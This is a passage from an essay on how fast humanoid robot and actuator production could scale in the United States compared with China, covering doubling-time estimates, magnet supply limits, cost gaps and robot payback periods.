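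Making robot parts in the United States requires nothing on this scale. A hundred companies the size of Harmonic Drive's American business would need fewer than 15,000 workers, so the workers' skills matter more than how many there are. Lee points out that if everybody in the chip industry disappeared, restarting production from the machines and textbooks they left behind might take decades. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on what these workers know because it is profitable, and that a capable enough system could work out the rest by experiment. For gears, each experiment would use machine time and steel, but an AI system that had learned the process in one plant could pass it on to the next almost at once.

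Cotra and Lee also disagree about whether to extrapolate from robot production. Cotra asks whether output that doubles every year should keep doing so, as it has for solar panels. Lee accepts that production and cost become fairly predictable once growth is under way, but doubts that today's robots are good enough to start from. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying at any likely price. Once a fully capable prototype exists, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to reach between 100 million and a billion robots. Going from 20,000 robots to 100 million takes about 12 doublings, so even this sceptical estimate implies a doubling every 10 to 20 months. Lee and Cotra disagree more about when the growth will start than about how fast it will be.

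Going from 20,000 humanoids a year, slightly more than the world made in 2025, to 10 million is a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings (log₂ 500 ≈ 9). Companies outside China start from at most 2,400 a year, judging by the first half of 2026.

| Growth in yearly output | Doublings | At one a year | At two a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World: 20,000 to 10 million | 9.0 | 9 years | 4.5 years |
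| Outside China: 2,400 to 100,000 | 5.4 | 5.4 years | 2.7 years |
| Outside China: 2,400 to 10 million | 12.0 | 12 years | 6 years |

Doubling output once a year is fast but has happened before. American aircraft output grew at that rate for four years in wartime. China's electric car industry doubled about every 15 months between 2011 and 2024, though the 2024 figure includes plug-in hybrids. I know of no complicated product whose output doubled twice a year for long, though humanoid shipments may be growing that fast now.

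Materials would become a problem towards the end. Making ten million robots a year, with 3.5 kilograms of magnets in each, would take 35,000 tonnes of magnets a year, about 60 per cent of what the IEA expects announced projects outside China to produce in 2035. The 100,000 robots in the second row would need 350 tonnes. Supplying the American market for the next several years is a much smaller task than starting an industrial explosion.

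### The same AI in China

Ciminelli told Schneider that it is "enormously naive" to believe the United States will "AI our way out of this". Chinese researchers are good at deep learning too, and China has its own self-driving systems. Ciminelli also argues that cheap intelligence makes factories more valuable, since a company that can design anything still has to make it. Ciminelli still expects robots to be widely used for simple handling work within two to four years.

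AI is unlikely to close the cost gap, because China has more factories in which to use it and more engineers who can correct its mistakes. According to The Robot Report, no country has automated its factories as decisively as China, partly because China feared that automation elsewhere would draw production back to the older industrial countries. If AI cuts costs by 30 per cent in both China and the United States, an American actuator that cost 2.25 times as much as a Chinese one will still cost 2.25 times as much.

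The argument is weaker against AI as a way to save time. If AI helps an American gear plant reach full volume nine months sooner, the plant has gained nine months regardless of what Chinese producers do. AI may even help a newcomer more than an established producer, because the newcomer has more to learn, but that depends on whether the knowledge is available. The Texas shell factory's Turkish supplier, for example, refused to disclose information that no AI system could have provided.

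American factories would also need foreign robots. Fanuc and Kuka make most of their robots abroad and ship them to the United States for final assembly and testing, according to Axios' *America's manufacturing future still needs foreign robots* (2025). This is a mild problem for fixed arms, since most come from allies, but a worse one for cheap humanoids, because the 2026 import restrictions keep out new Chinese models. Knuhtsen told Schneider that access to Unitree's robots had been the main driver of American humanoid research, so cutting it off would slow the companies that are supposed to build replacements.

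Humanoids are not yet reliable enough for this to hold up many factories. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Knuhtsen says that a G1 carrying boxes now has to cool down for ten to fifteen minutes after working for five to ten. Even if the robot worked only 40 per cent of the time, it would still pay for itself in 15 weeks. But the calculation fails for most factory jobs in 2026, because the robot is much slower than a person, breaks down often or can't do the job at all.

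Using Chinese robots to build an American parts industry would be less risky than relying on Chinese magnets. If China stopped exporting robots, those already delivered could keep loading machines as long as their owners had spare parts and control of the software. A motor factory needs new magnets for every motor it makes, so if magnet exports stopped, it would have to halt production once its stock ran out.
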